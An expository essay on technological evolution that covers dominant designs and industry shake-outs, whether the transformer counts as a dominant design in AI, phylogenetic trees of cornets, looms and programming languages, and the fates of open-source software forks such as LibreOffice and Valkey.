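Johann Peter Murmann and Koen Frenken reviewed the research on dominant designs in 2006 and found that researchers used the term for different things. Some meant a whole product, others the way its parts fit together, and others a single component or a production process. They also disagreed about whether a design wins because it is the best compromise between buyers' needs, is the cheapest to make in large numbers, has the most compatible products, or has the most powerful backers.

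Murmann and Frenken propose treating a product as nested levels: the whole system, its subsystems and their components. Each level can have its own cycle. To decide which parts matter most, they borrow pleiotropy from biology, where it means that one gene affects several traits. A core component affects many of the things users care about. A car's engine affects its speed, range, noise, price and weight, while its radio affects hardly any of these. On their account, a dominant design exists when most products in a class share the same operating principle and core components, even if the peripheral components keep changing.

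This helps with cases like the rotary kiln, but someone still has to decide how finely to describe the core. The history of cars shows how much this matters. In the account above, the dominant design is the Model T of 1909. Utterback and Fernando Suárez later dated it to 1923, when Dodge introduced an all-steel closed body. Utterback's count of firms also peaks in 1923, but it leaves out companies that lasted less than five years. The fuller lists that Steven Klepper used peak in 1909, at around 270 producers. Either date can therefore be made to fit the theory, depending on which list is used.

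People also usually recognise a dominant design only afterwards. Anderson and Tushman's definition makes this unavoidable, because it requires a design to keep half the market for four years. George White suggested in 1978 that a future dominant design shows early signs, such as removing a basic technical limit without imposing a severe new one, making improvements in other parts more valuable, opening new markets and building on existing operations. These signs can help people guess which design will win, but many designs that failed must have looked promising on some of them too.

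### Shake-outs without a dominant design

Klepper explained shake-outs without assuming that any design wins. His model, published in 1996, starts from the fact that a cheaper way of making a product saves money on every unit, so it is worth more to a large producer. Suppose that spending $r$ on process research cuts the cost of each unit by $a\sqrt{r}$, so that each extra dollar brings a smaller saving than the last. A firm that makes $Q$ units gains

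$$Q\,a\sqrt{r} - r$$

which is greatest when $r = a^2Q^2/4$. The cost per unit then falls by $a^2Q/2$. With $a = 0.01$, a firm that makes 10,000 cars a year should spend $2,500 and will save 50 cents per car. A firm that makes 100,000 should spend $250,000 and will save $5 per car. The larger firm is not better at research, but it has more cars to spread the cost over.

In Klepper's account, firms can only expand gradually, so there is room for newcomers while the industry is young. The early and capable firms grow, cut their costs further and push down the price. Eventually no newcomer can start large enough to make a profit, so entry stops, while small producers continue to leave. Product variety also declines, because fewer firms are left to try different designs. Convergence on a design can therefore be a result of this shake-out, whereas Utterback treats it as the cause.

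The two accounts imply different patterns of company failure. If a dominant design causes the shake-out, the risk of failure should rise at about the time the design appears. If size does, early entrants should have an advantage throughout, and no particular event should mark the start. In 2005 Klepper and Kenneth Simons compared the American producers of cars, tyres, television sets and penicillin. They concluded that no single technological event had triggered the shake-outs, which were part of a longer competitive process that favoured early entrants. This is fairly strong evidence against the dominant design as the usual cause of shake-outs, though designs may still converge for other reasons.

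Some industries go a long time without a shakeout or convergence on one design. For decades, gas, solid-state and semiconductor lasers served such different users that a firm that cut the cost of one type gained little in the markets for the others. In Klepper's terms, each producer could spread its research over only a small part of the industry's sales. Patents can also keep several designs in use, as Anderson and Tushman's results imply, because rivals have to work around the leading design.

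### Where discontinuities come from

Anderson and Tushman's cycle begins with a discontinuity but does not explain why it happens when it does. Funk's *Technological Change within Hierarchies* looks for the answer in computer components. Better vacuum tubes and magnetic tape made the first mainframe computers possible. Much of the improvement came from outside the computer industry, since radios drove the development of tubes and music players drove the development of tape. Better semiconductors later made minicomputers and personal computers possible.

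These new kinds of computer initially had slower processors and smaller memories than earlier machines, but they were important because they were cheaper and reached new customers. Funk therefore considers Anderson and Tushman's discontinuities within minicomputers, such as the introduction of integrated circuits, small compared with the arrival of the minicomputer itself. A record of peak performance would not show that arrival as a jump, because the minicomputer performed worse than a mainframe.

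Funk also explains why a dominant design comes some time after a discontinuity. Between 1953 and 1964, computer memory grew 66 times larger and processing 43 times faster, which allowed programs with about 100 times as many lines, but programmers' productivity only doubled or tripled. Software therefore became the expensive part, and owners gained more from reusing programs on their next machine than from a little more speed. The System/360, a family of compatible machines, appeared at that point. Later improvements in transistors and memory fitted its rules, so they strengthened the design instead of replacing it.

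A change in prices can also unsettle a design. American cement makers could have adopted an energy-saving European dry process from 1953, but they stayed with the wet process because fuel was cheap, demand was high, and neither they nor their equipment suppliers knew how to solve the dry process's early problems. After the 1973 oil crisis raised fuel prices, foreign companies entered the American market with the dry process.

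### Is the transformer a dominant design?

The transformer is the most likely candidate for a dominant design in AI. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, mostly at Google, introduced it in 2017 for translation. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Recurrent networks, which preceded the transformer, processed one token at a time and carried forward a running summary. In a transformer, an operation called attention compares each token with the others and gathers information from the most relevant ones, and another layer then processes each token separately. Training does not have to go through the text in order, so it suits chips that do many calculations at once.

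*The Transformer Paradigm* (2026) argues that the transformer introduced a new principle of processing and was more than an enlargement of earlier neural networks. It treats the transformer as an exemplar in the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's sense, a success striking enough to attract a research community and open enough to leave it plenty of problems to solve. This fits the idea of a discontinuity well. The paper also notes that the original transformer lacked the abilities of present systems, which came with later development and scaling.

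By Anderson and Tushman's rule, the discontinuity should not itself have become the standard, and in detail it did not. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* finds OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) surprisingly similar in structure to DeepSeek V3 (2024) and Meta's Llama 4 (2025). But newer models represent word order differently, share some of the attention calculations to save memory, and use a different mathematical function in the layers between attention layers. Many recent models also divide those in-between layers into "experts" and use only a few for each token. DeepSeek V3, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights at a time, according to Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand*.

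If the design is defined only as layers of attention with processing layers between them, the transformer very probably meets the test of accounting for half of new products for four years, but nobody seems to have published the count needed to confirm this. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) lists published architectures, but the list is neither exhaustive nor weighted by market share. The makers of leading closed models disclose little about their designs. The Integrated Intelligence's *At the base, the architecture wars are over* (2026) reports only that these models are widely believed to follow the same recipe as the open ones.

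The transformer also fits most of White's early signs. It removed the need to train on text in sequence, and it made better chips and larger collections of text more valuable. But it brought a new limit, because full attention compares each token with every earlier one. A text of 100,000 tokens requires about five billion comparisons, and doubling its length quadruples that number. If each token is compared with only the latest 4,000, the total for 100,000 tokens falls to about 390 million.

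### Rivals that became components

Most of the current variety comes from attempts to reduce the computation that full attention requires. Sliding-window attention compares each token only with its recent neighbours. Other forms of sparse attention choose which tokens to compare, and linear attention replaces the comparisons with a calculation that grows in proportion to the length of the text. State-space models, such as Mamba, the best known, go back to a running summary of fixed size in a form that is fast to train. These summaries can lose details that full attention would preserve, so developers often combine the two.

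*The Integrated Intelligence* describes the outcome as a common recipe of a few full-attention layers among layers that need less computation. *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (2025) predicts that full attention will remain central in the strongest models, alongside hybrid elements. A note added to the paper in May 2026 lists four open models that combine full and sparse attention and had reached the upper ranks of public leaderboards. The table lists these four models, along with three hybrids that Dubach describes.

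| Model | Developer | How it handles the text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31b) | Google | Sliding-window and global attention |
| MiMo-v2.5-pro | Xiaomi | Sliding-window and global attention |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | Global attention at first, sparse attention from partway through training |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | Compressed forms of sparse and global attention |
| Qwen3-Next | Alibaba | Three parts linear attention to one part full attention |
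| Jamba | AI21 | Seven parts Mamba to one part attention |
| Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning | Microsoft | Three quarters of the layers are Mamba |

Murmann and Frenken's levels help explain this. At the level of the whole system, the transformer's basic plan has lasted, and rivals such as Mamba have mostly spread as components within it. One level down, the way tokens exchange information is still in ferment. Attention is a core component because it affects speed, memory, cost and the ability to use long documents. On a strict reading, the dominant design is therefore narrower than "the transformer" and not yet settled. The name also fits some hybrids poorly, since a model with seven parts Mamba to one part attention is arguably a state-space model with some attention in it.

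Research may have settled more than the products have. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) measured how unevenly researchers spread their attention across the main keywords of 7.18 million papers from 1990 to 2025. It used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every keyword gets equal use and approaches 1 when a few get nearly all of it. The coefficient stayed flat through the rise of the Web and the deep-learning breakthrough of 2012, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after the transformer appeared. AI's share of computer-science papers grew from 40% to over 55% in the same period. But keywords record topics, so thousands of papers on new uses of language models would raise the coefficient even if those models had very different designs.

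Long inputs could push developers away from full attention, as the price of oil pushed cement makers away from the wet process, by making an existing drawback much more serious. So far the change has mostly been competence-enhancing, since a developer that replaces some attention layers keeps its training data, its chips and most of its methods. Established developers should therefore lead the way, and several of the hybrids in the table do come from large companies. The lock-in that Abernathy and Utterback saw at Ford is also weaker here, because developers regularly train new models and can change the design each time. GLM-5.1's developers even changed the form of attention during training. Chips take much longer to replace, so a design that ran badly on the chips developers already own would be much harder to adopt.

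## Can the ancestry of designed objects be reconstructed as a family tree?

Biologists usually draw ancestry as a tree whose branches can split but never rejoin, and they call a reconstructed tree of descent a phylogeny. Designed objects fit a tree less easily, because designs with several sources are common in every technology. Jamba, for example, descends from research on both attention and Mamba. Archaeologists, linguists and a few palaeontologists have nonetheless tried to reconstruct phylogenies of pots, baskets, looms, musical instruments and programming languages. The method would be very useful if it worked, because the records of firms and patents seldom show who copied from whom, and researchers could infer this from the objects themselves.

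### Building a tree

The simplest version of the method looks for the tree that requires the fewest changes.

1. Choose the objects, which should all be of one kind, such as kettles.

2. Make a table with a row for each object and a column for each trait. Enter 1 where the object has the trait and 0 where it does not.

3. Pick an outgroup, which is a close relative from outside the group. If the outgroup lacks a trait that some members of the group have, the trait probably arose within the group. Members that share such a new trait probably share an ancestor that had it.

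4. Search for the tree on which the traits change the fewest times. There are only 15 ways to join five objects by two-way splits, so a program can try them all. For 36 objects there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷, so the program has to start from some reasonable trees and improve them by small rearrangements.

5. Measure how well the best tree fits the table.

A common measure of fit is the retention index:

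$$\mathrm{RI} = \frac{G - S}{G - M}$$

Here $S$ is the number of changes on the best tree. $G$ is the most the table could require, which is the number needed if every object had descended separately from one ancestor. $M$ is the fewest possible if each trait could have its own ideal tree. The index is 1 when all the traits fit the same tree and 0 when the tree explains the table no better than having no branches.

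Suppose one firm developed kettles A and B from one of its earlier models, and another firm developed C and D from one of its own. A plain older kettle serves as the outgroup.

| Kettle | Cordless base | Automatic switch-off | Water gauge | Spout filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain kettle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

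If all the kettles had descended separately, each of the four traits would have had to arise twice, so $G$ is 8. On a tree that groups A with B and C with D, each trait arises once, so $S$ is 4. No tree could need fewer than four origins, so $M$ is also 4 and the index is 1.

Suppose the maker of C copies the automatic switch-off. The best tree is still the true one, but the switch-off has to arise twice on it, so $S$ rises to 5 and the index falls to 3/4. If the maker of D then copies the switch-off too, every kettle except the outgroup has it.

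| History | $G$ | $S$ | $M$ | Retention index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each trait stays in its own line | 8 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |
| C's maker copies the switch-off | 8 | 5 | 4 | 0.75 |
| D's maker copies it too | 7 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |

In the last row, a single change explains the switch-off on any tree, so the index returns to 1. But the best tree now wrongly implies that a common ancestor of all four kettles had an automatic switch-off. Because the index falls when a few makers copy an idea and recovers when all of them do, the most successful ideas may show no sign of having been copied.

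### Cornets

To find out how often the method goes wrong, researchers need objects whose history they already know. The palaeontologist Niles Eldredge had such objects in his collection of cornets, which are small brass instruments similar to trumpets. According to *Cornets* (2013), a post on a blog about phylogenetic networks, he first drew a tree of 36 instruments based on 17 traits. The tree looked more like a bush, with bursts in which the same feature appeared in many lines at once.

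A family tree cannot show a new feature moving into an older design, as happened with the cornet. Around 1855 the Paris maker Antoine Courtois moved the bell, the flared end of the tube, from the right of the valves to the left, which gave the player a better grip. British makers adopted the idea almost immediately. By the 1860s, makers were also putting left-hand bells on cornets with an older type of valve, which they still sold as cheaper models.

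Designs can also come back. The "shepherd's crook" cornet, named after a deep bend in its tubing, was the dominant cornet design in the later nineteenth century and almost disappeared around 1900. Makers sell it again today, because old instruments, catalogues and drawings preserve its design. Extinct species don't return, so a tree-building program would treat a modern shepherd's crook as the latest member of a line that had survived unnoticed for a century.

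Independent invention causes a different error. In the late 1830s François Périnet designed a valve in which air passes across the piston, whereas the earlier Stölzel valve sent it up or down inside. Périnet solved the same problem in a new way rather than modifying the older valve. If a researcher recorded both as "piston valve", the tree would show the two inventions as a single inherited trait.

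Eldredge and Ilya Tëmkin published a new version in 2007, covering 39 cornets. This time they built a network that allowed cross-links between lines, along with one tree made by the fewest-changes method and another made by joining the most similar instruments. They then added the cross-links to the similarity tree, leaving out those that no trait supported on any of the fewest-changes trees. *Cornets* doubts that anyone else could repeat this mixture of methods. But Erwin (2011) points out in *A Paleontological Look at History* that the records of the instrument were good enough for Tëmkin and Eldredge to see where tree-building had failed. The developers of some AI models also record which earlier model they started from, and these records allow the same kind of check.

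### How tree-like is culture?

Cornet makers worked in a competitive industry and could buy one another's instruments, so cornets may be unusually hard to arrange in a family tree. Collard, Shennan and Tehrani (2006), in *Branching, blending, and the evolution of cultural similarities and differences*, asked how well cultural data in general fit such trees. Some anthropologists held that trade and exchange had always mattered more to culture than descent. If so, cultural data should fit trees worse than biological data, which reflect the splitting of species.

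They built the best tree for each of 21 biological data sets, such as the DNA of lizards and the anatomy of seals, and for each of 21 cultural ones. The cultural sets included Californian baskets, arrowheads and other projectile points, Turkmen carpets, warfare practices and early Christian beliefs. The average retention index was 0.61 for biology and 0.59 for culture, and the difference was far from statistically significant. They concluded that nobody should assume in advance that cultures mostly branch or that they mostly blend.

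That conclusion is reasonable, but the result is weaker evidence for branching than it looks. Morrison's *Are phylogenetic patterns the same in anthropology and biology?* found that cultural data fits trees about as well as genetic data does, but worse than data on bodies and behaviour. His related post, *Are genotype or phenotype data more tree-like?* (2014), gives average indices of about 0.5 for genetic data and 0.7 for data on bodies and behaviour. Averaging Collard and colleagues' figures separately for these two kinds of data shows the same difference.

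| Data in Collard and colleagues' study | Data sets | Average retention index |
|---|---|---|
| Animals' bodies and behaviour | 11 | 0.69 |
| Culture | 21 | 0.59 |
| Animals' DNA | 10 | 0.51 |

Animal DNA fits trees worst, even though it is certainly inherited. One reason is that each position in DNA has only four possible letters, so the same mutation often happens on separate branches. Baskets have no such limit, so a similar index for them may have a different cause, such as copying between neighbours. Morrison takes the cultural results to mean that horizontal transfer has been important.

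Two of the cultural data sets show how poorly the index identifies the process behind a score. The Californian baskets score 0.71, among the highest of the 21. But Collard and colleagues cite an earlier study that found the baskets' similarity depended mainly on how near their makers lived to each other, which points to exchange. The Turkmen weaving designs score only 0.44, although an earlier study by two of the three researchers concluded that these designs changed mainly by branching.

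Exchange can produce a high index if people copy mostly from their closest neighbours. Villages in one valley then share many features and neighbouring valleys share a few, so the baskets fall into groups within groups, as they would if each village had split off from an older one. But a set of traits that appear and disappear easily can have a low index even if every weaver learned only from her mother.

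About half of these cultural data sets describe objects or buildings, but none describes an industrial product. The results for baskets do not carry over to kettles or computers, because a village basket maker learns from relatives and neighbours, while an engineer can take apart a product from the other side of the world.

### Which traits stay in the family?

Some parts of a design are easier to borrow than others. Buckley, Kopp and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Contrasting modes of cultural evolution*, which looks at the Kra-Dai peoples of southern China and Southeast Asia, whose languages include Thai and Lao. Daughters there usually learn to use a loom from their mothers. The researchers compared 29 looms on 216 traits and built a separate tree of about 100 languages from words for 90 basic concepts. They used Bayesian methods, which find the range of trees that the data make probable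 rather than the single tree with the fewest changes.

The loom and language trees were broadly similar. For example, the looms and languages of the Hlai people, on the island of Hainan, both separated early from the others. The traits of the loom's basic structure gave nearly the same tree as the full set of traits, but the traits used for weaving patterns gave a poor tree, because weavers exchange patterning devices more freely and some looms have none.

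Looms also have parts that depend on other parts, a problem that rarely arises with words. For example, a loom without overhead beams also lacks anything that would hang from them, such as the heavy comb that beats the threads into place. Counting each missing part as separate evidence can exaggerate how different two looms are. Buckley and colleagues sorted the traits into four levels of dependence and gave the dependent ones less weight, which changed the tree very little. The basic traits changed most slowly, much as a core component does in Murmann and Frenken's account of dominant designs.

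Linguists have long used a similar distinction. They build their trees mainly from a list of about 200 words for things every language has to name, such as "mother" and "sun", because speakers seldom replace these with foreign words. Crafa (2015), in *Modelling the Evolution of Programming Languages*, doubts that anyone could agree on such a list for programming languages, and this makes their ancestry much harder to reconstruct.

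Valverde and Solé (2015), in *Punctuated equilibrium in the large-scale evolution of programming languages*, studied 347 programming languages from the 1950s to 2010 without needing a list of traits. They used Wikipedia's records of which languages had influenced which, and measured similarity by comparing the languages' positions in this web of influences, much as an online shop finds similar products by comparing who bought them. In their summary of the work, *Modeling the Evolution of Programming Languages*, they report that the resulting backbone of main influences matched the classes of language that specialists recognise. New languages appeared in bursts, many of them combining features from several older languages, and design ideas passed widely between the main lines.

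Crafa suspects that even this understates the cross-links, because the method fits a tree to a history that is mostly a network. The data also describe influence rather than inheritance. A Wikipedia entry records someone's opinion that one language influenced another, and famous languages probably get more than their share of such credit.

She also has a more basic objection, about variation. If the members of a species are the programs written in one language, they cannot vary in their language, because a computer rejects a program that breaks the rules, sometimes for a single missing bracket. A Darwinian account therefore has to treat languages, or successive versions of them, as the population. Their designers produce the variation and often help to decide which languages succeed.

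### Networks

A network allows an object to have more than one parent. In the kettle example, where C's maker copied the switch-off, a network would keep the true tree and add a link from the line of A and B to C. This describes the history better than a tree on which the switch-off appears twice. A network is also the only way to draw the ancestry of something like the laser printer, which had at least three sources.

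Linguists use networks to find borrowing that a tree misses. English borrowed about 8% of its basic vocabulary, mostly from Norse and French. Nelson-Sathi, List and colleagues looked for hidden borrowing among 2,346 sets of related words in 84 Indo-European languages. Morrison (2014), in *Is the Tree of Life the Best Metaphor, Model, or Heuristic*, argues that biologists should also begin with a network, because some parts of a history are more tree-like than others. A network can also show a history that is a tree.

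Every link added to a network improves its fit, so with enough links it can fit any table perfectly, even one of random numbers. Researchers therefore need a rule for when a link is justified, and the rule for cornets was largely improvised. Networks also rely on conflicts between traits to detect copying. Once D's maker has copied the switch-off too, the kettle table contains no conflict, and a network would give the same wrong answer as the tree. Only outside evidence, such as a dated catalogue or a patent, would correct it.

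### Counting births and deaths

Researchers who cannot reconstruct a tree can still study how designs appear and disappear. Gjesfjeld, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Competition and extinction explain the evolution of diversity in American automobiles*, used a method that palaeontologists developed for fossils, which needs only the first and last appearance of each kind. They used eBay's car parts finder to collect data on 3,575 car and truck models that 172 makers produced in the United States between 1896 and 2014. They treated a model's first year of production as its birth and its last as its death.

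The birth and death rates both fell about fourfold over the period. The birth rate dropped around 1933 and again around 1984, and the death rate around 1935 and 1960. By 2014, for every 100 models on sale, makers were introducing about 10 a year and dropping about 12. At that death rate a model lasts eight or nine years on average, compared with about two years at four times that rate. Deaths have exceeded births since the 1980s, and only 135 models remained on sale in 2014.

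Gjesfjeld and colleagues then tested what drives the rates. In one version of their model, the birth rate is

$$\lambda = \lambda_0\, e^{\gamma D}$$

where $D$ is the number of models on sale and $\lambda_0$ sets the general level. If $\gamma$ is negative, makers launch fewer new models when the market is crowded. A similar equation covers deaths. They also tried the price of oil and the growth of the economy in place of $D$, and the number of models explained the changes far better than either.

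They interpret this as competition between models, and the falling rates as what the theory of dominant designs predicts. Both readings are plausible, though the evidence is indirect. The number of models on sale also reflects how many firms are left in the industry, and oil and economic growth are only two of the many outside influences they could have tested. The study also identifies models by name, but a maker can redesign a car completely and keep the name, or sell the same car under a new one. Longer model lives may therefore show that established names have become more valuable, not that designs change less.

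The study also shows how risky it is to extrapolate from current rates. Gjesfjeld and colleagues counted 28 hybrid and electric models on sale worldwide in 2014, with about 25 births and 12 deaths a year for every 100 models. If those rates held, there would be nearly 200 models 15 years later. When they assumed instead that crowding would affect these cars as strongly as it had affected American cars in general, the predicted growth was slower.

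### What a good tree is evidence for

A tree that fits well and agrees with outside records is good evidence of heredity, meaning that traits stay together as they pass from older designs to newer ones. Gray, Greenhill and Ross argue that such descent with modification does not need a gene-like unit of inheritance.

A family tree is not evidence of selection, however well it fits. Suppose the cordless line of kettles has twenty descendants and the other line has two. The cordless base may have attracted buyers, or the firm that made it may have had more money for advertising. Because the base arose only once on this tree, no analysis of the tree can separate its effect from the effects of whatever else was distinctive about that firm.

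The car study has the opposite gap. It records the births and deaths of car models but not their ancestors or traits, so it cannot show whether models with some feature left more successors than models without it. Selection would be easier to detect if cordless bases had arisen separately in several countries and the kettles with them had multiplied each time, even though such independent invention causes errors in reconstructed family trees.

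Such a test also needs the designs that failed, which are the ones most likely to be missing. A collector can buy a cornet that sold in thousands far more easily than one that sold in dozens. If the cordless kettles that nobody bought have all been thrown away, the cordless line will look more successful than it was.

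## What happens to software projects after they fork?

Open-source licences let anyone copy a program's source code, change it and publish the result, which programmers call a fork. Failed physical products are usually thrown away, but abandoned software often stays online with a dated record of every change its developers made. Open-source software therefore makes it easier than most technologies do to see which designs leave descendants.

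Copying the code takes almost no effort. Git, the program most developers use to manage changes, makes an exact copy that includes the project's whole history. The copy doesn't come with the maintainers, who review and approve changes, or the users, or usually the right to the name. *Code forking in open-source software* (2010) describes DrProject, which its developers forked from an older tool called Trac. The fork was easier to maintain and use, but it lost the help of Trac's developers.

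### Temporary forks and hard forks

GitHub, the largest site for hosting open-source code, made forking an ordinary way to contribute. A programmer who wants to fix a bug in someone else's project forks it, changes the copy, and sends a pull request, which asks the maintainers to add the change to the original. Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2020), in *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, call this a social fork. In a hard fork, the developers of the copy continue to develop it independently of the original.

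GitHub had about 47 million forks in June 2019, and the vast majority had no activity after the copying. Zhou and colleagues wrote a program to find the hard forks among them. It looked for signs such as a new name, a year of development, or at least 100 commits (recorded changes) of the fork's own, then dropped projects that almost nobody had marked as interesting and those that had returned 30% or more of their commits to the original. This left 15,306 hard forks, about one fork in 3,000. The researchers checked 300 of these by hand and judged 14 to be mistakes. The program could find only forks that GitHub labels as forks. According to *Forking Without Clicking* (2020), GitHub does not label several copies of the Linux kernel, because kernel developers copy it directly with Git.

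More than half of the 18 maintainers whom Zhou and colleagues interviewed had first forked a project to contribute to it, and split off after its maintainers rejected their changes or did not reply. *Variant Forks* (Businge, Zerouali and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 105 fork maintainers, one of whom described a pull request from February 2018 that had drawn 218 comments and was still open in October 2021. Another study by Zhou and others, cited in *Same File, Different Changes* (2021), found that projects that accept a smaller share of pull requests are more likely to have hard forks. Rejecting a change may therefore lead to a new lineage instead of eliminating the variant.

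### Which side survives?

*A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks* (Robles and González-Barahona, 2012) found 220 forks by searching the English Wikipedia in August 2011. Only 13 dated from before 1998, but from 2003 there were about 20 a year. The most common main reason for forking was technical (27%), usually that the original project's developers would not add some feature. In 20% of cases the original had been or might be abandoned, in 13% the fork's founders wanted more open development, and in 11% the reason was legal.

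The two surveys report very different outcomes after a fork. The GitHub column covers the 14,254 hard forks whose original project was still active when they split.

| Outcome | Forks in Wikipedia | Hard forks on GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Both remained active | 43.6% | 5% |
| The original stopped first | 29.8% | 51% |
| The fork stopped first | 13.8% | 44% |
| Both stopped | 8.7% | Not counted separately |
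| The fork rejoined the original | 3.2% | Not counted separately |

Most of the difference probably comes from which projects each survey covered. Forks mentioned in Wikipedia tend to be well known. The GitHub list included any project that three users had marked as interesting, so it must include many that depend on one person's spare time. A GitHub fork that outlived its original may also have stopped being developed since.

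The 29.8% in the Wikipedia column includes 44 forks that people started because the original was dead or dying. Without them, 21 originals stopped while their fork continued, and 30 forks stopped while their original continued. Robles and González-Barahona list 44 forks in total with abandonment as the main reason, so apparently none of these rescues had failed. On GitHub, 420 of 1,052 attempts to revive an inactive project did not stay active for more than two quarters, so Wikipedia seems to have few articles on failed rescues.

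Robles and González-Barahona conclude that forking keeps software alive, because both the original project and the fork had stopped in only 8.7% of cases. That conclusion is too strong for their sample. Small projects often die whether or not they are forked, so a fair test would compare forked projects with similar unforked ones, which neither survey did.

### How much code still passes between them?

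Forks can keep exchanging improvements after they separate, and Git lets developers copy a single commit from one to another. An earlier study by Businge and others found that only about 11% of 10,979 pairs of original and fork had done so. In Zhou and colleagues' data the figure is 16%. They counted 1,889 cases of code passing from the original to the fork and 922 in the other direction. Both percentages are probably too low because Git often records a borrowed change as a new commit, and Zhou and colleagues' figure also leaves out the forks that returned the most code.

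In *Mind the Gap* (2026), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues studied 3,820 active forks of popular projects. Maintainers of the original projects accepted about 90% of these forks' pull requests, but the median fork submitted only about 7% of its commits. Many of the other commits must have been useful only to the fork. In a sample of 5,000 rejected pull requests, only 17% involved any technical concern, while a quarter duplicated existing work.

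The maintainers of a fork and of the original project often have little contact. Of the maintainers whom Businge and colleagues surveyed, 79% said the two projects had no active maintainers in common, and just over half said the two sides had never discussed the direction of the project. Exchange also becomes harder as the code diverges. *Refactoring-Aware Patch Integration Across Structurally Divergent Java Forks* (2025) found that 64.4% of bug fixes from one fork did not apply cleanly to another with Git's usual command. Less exchange then leads to more divergence, somewhat as it does in animal populations that stop interbreeding.

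Forks also inherit faults. A security flaw reported in 2019 affected both the text editor Vim and its hard fork Neovim, so both needed the fix. Zhu and colleagues examined 153 cases in which one project in a family of forks had a security fix that another apparently lacked, and confirmed 83 as potential vulnerabilities.

### Linux distributions

A Linux distribution combines the Linux kernel with thousands of other programs and a system for installing and updating them. Debian dates from 1993, Ubuntu began as a copy of Debian in 2004, and Linux Mint began as a copy of Ubuntu in 2006. Ubuntu and Mint inherited Debian's format for software packages, and all three still use it. Robles and González-Barahona call such systems derivations rather than forks, because their makers try to keep them compatible.

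Ubuntu's developers bring in new versions of Debian's packages for each release. Ubuntu therefore keeps inheriting from its parent project, unlike an animal, which inherits its parents' genes only at conception.

Programs also spread between families of distributions. In 2010 engineers at Red Hat, which has its own family, began work on systemd, a program that starts and manages the other programs on a computer. Red Hat's Fedora distribution adopted it in 2011, and Debian and Ubuntu in 2015. Some Debian developers and users objected and created Devuan, a fork of Debian without systemd. A family tree based only on whether distributions use systemd would group Debian with Fedora instead of with Devuan.

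CentOS was a free Linux distribution that volunteers built from the published source code of Red Hat's commercial one. In December 2020 Red Hat, which by then controlled CentOS, announced that it would end the distribution a year later. Rocky Linux and AlmaLinux, both built from the same source code, appeared in 2021. The two were nearly identical, so who ran each project probably mattered more to users than the code.

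### OpenOffice and LibreOffice

Sun Microsystems published the code of its office programs in 2000 under the name OpenOffice.org. Oracle bought Sun in 2010, and later that year a group of contributors set up the Document Foundation because they wanted a project independent of any one company. They asked Oracle for the OpenOffice.org name, did not get it, and called their fork LibreOffice. Ubuntu and Fedora switched to LibreOffice in 2011, and many of their users changed office programs by updating their computers.

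Oracle gave the original code and name to the Apache Software Foundation in 2011. Apache OpenOffice still exists, but since 2014 its developers have released mostly small updates, while LibreOffice has regularly released new versions. A survey of outcomes would count this as a case where both projects survived.

LibreOffice's developers may use Apache's code, but Apache's licensing rules do not let its developers use most of LibreOffice's. The OpenOffice name has kept its value, however. In 2020 the Document Foundation published an open letter asking the Apache project to tell its users about LibreOffice, because many people still looked for OpenOffice and did not know that most of the development had moved.

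### Redis and Valkey

In March 2024 Redis Inc. replaced the permissive open-source licence for Redis, its in-memory database, with two more restrictive ones. Its chief executive, Rowan Trollope, said he would not be surprised if Amazon sponsored a fork, and FOSS Force soon reported that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Oracle were among the backers of one. The Linux Foundation (2024) announced the fork, Valkey, on 28 March. It continued from Redis 7.2.4 under the old licence, and its founding contributors came from AWS, Ericsson, Oracle and Google, according to the Linux Foundation's *Forking Ahead*.

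The Valkey project reports that the number of participating companies rose from 22 to 47 in its first year. AWS's *Valkey turns two* reports that after two years the project had more than 225 contributors, over 1,500 pull requests and more than 100 million downloads of the packaged version from Docker, a service for distributing software. Downloads had grown 17-fold in a year. AWS sponsors Valkey and sells it as a service. Automated systems may download the same package many times, so the download count is a poor guide to the number of users. None of these figures measures how many users have left Redis.

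Redis has since adopted an open-source licence again, but a stricter one, the AGPL. According to Techzine's *Valkey the open source Redis fork built for true community governance*, Redis can therefore take code from Valkey, but Valkey cannot take new code from Redis. The projects have also developed some similar features independently, including one for slot statistics that Redis had initially rejected. Like the cornet's two piston valves, such features could be mistaken for traits inherited from a common ancestor.

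*The New Dynamics of Open Source* (2024) notes that few companies have moved their projects away from open-source licences, and that even fewer of these changes led to a fork.

### What decides which fork grows?

Right after a hard fork, both projects have the same code, so its quality cannot explain why one attracts more people at first. LibreOffice and Valkey both began without the original project's name, but with experienced contributors and organisations willing to support them. Most differences in the code came later and depended largely on where the developers had gone.

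The developers of Wireshark, a program for analysing network traffic, had to drop its original name, Ethereal, because of a trademark problem, and continued with the same code under the new name. Robles and González-Barahona left it out of their count because the community never split. Apache OpenOffice kept its name but lost most of its developers, and it has clearly done worse than Wireshark. This comparison of two projects isn't strong evidence, but it suggests that a project's developers matter more in the long run than its name.

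Users can take a long time to follow developers to a new fork. In 2025 researchers disclosed a serious flaw in a family of Rust libraries that unpack archive files. The most widely used of these, tokio-tar, had no active maintainer to fix it, so users had to move to another fork. Zhu and colleagues note that nobody had announced the end of maintenance and that many programs still depended on tokio-tar.

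Heredity is clearer in software forks than in any of the earlier cases. A fork starts on a known date with an exact copy of a known parent's code, and forking is a form of reproduction, which a firm's growth is not. But a hard fork can weaken its parent because developers cannot work full-time on both, much as a law firm suffers when its partners leave. There is also plenty of variation, nearly all of it deliberate.

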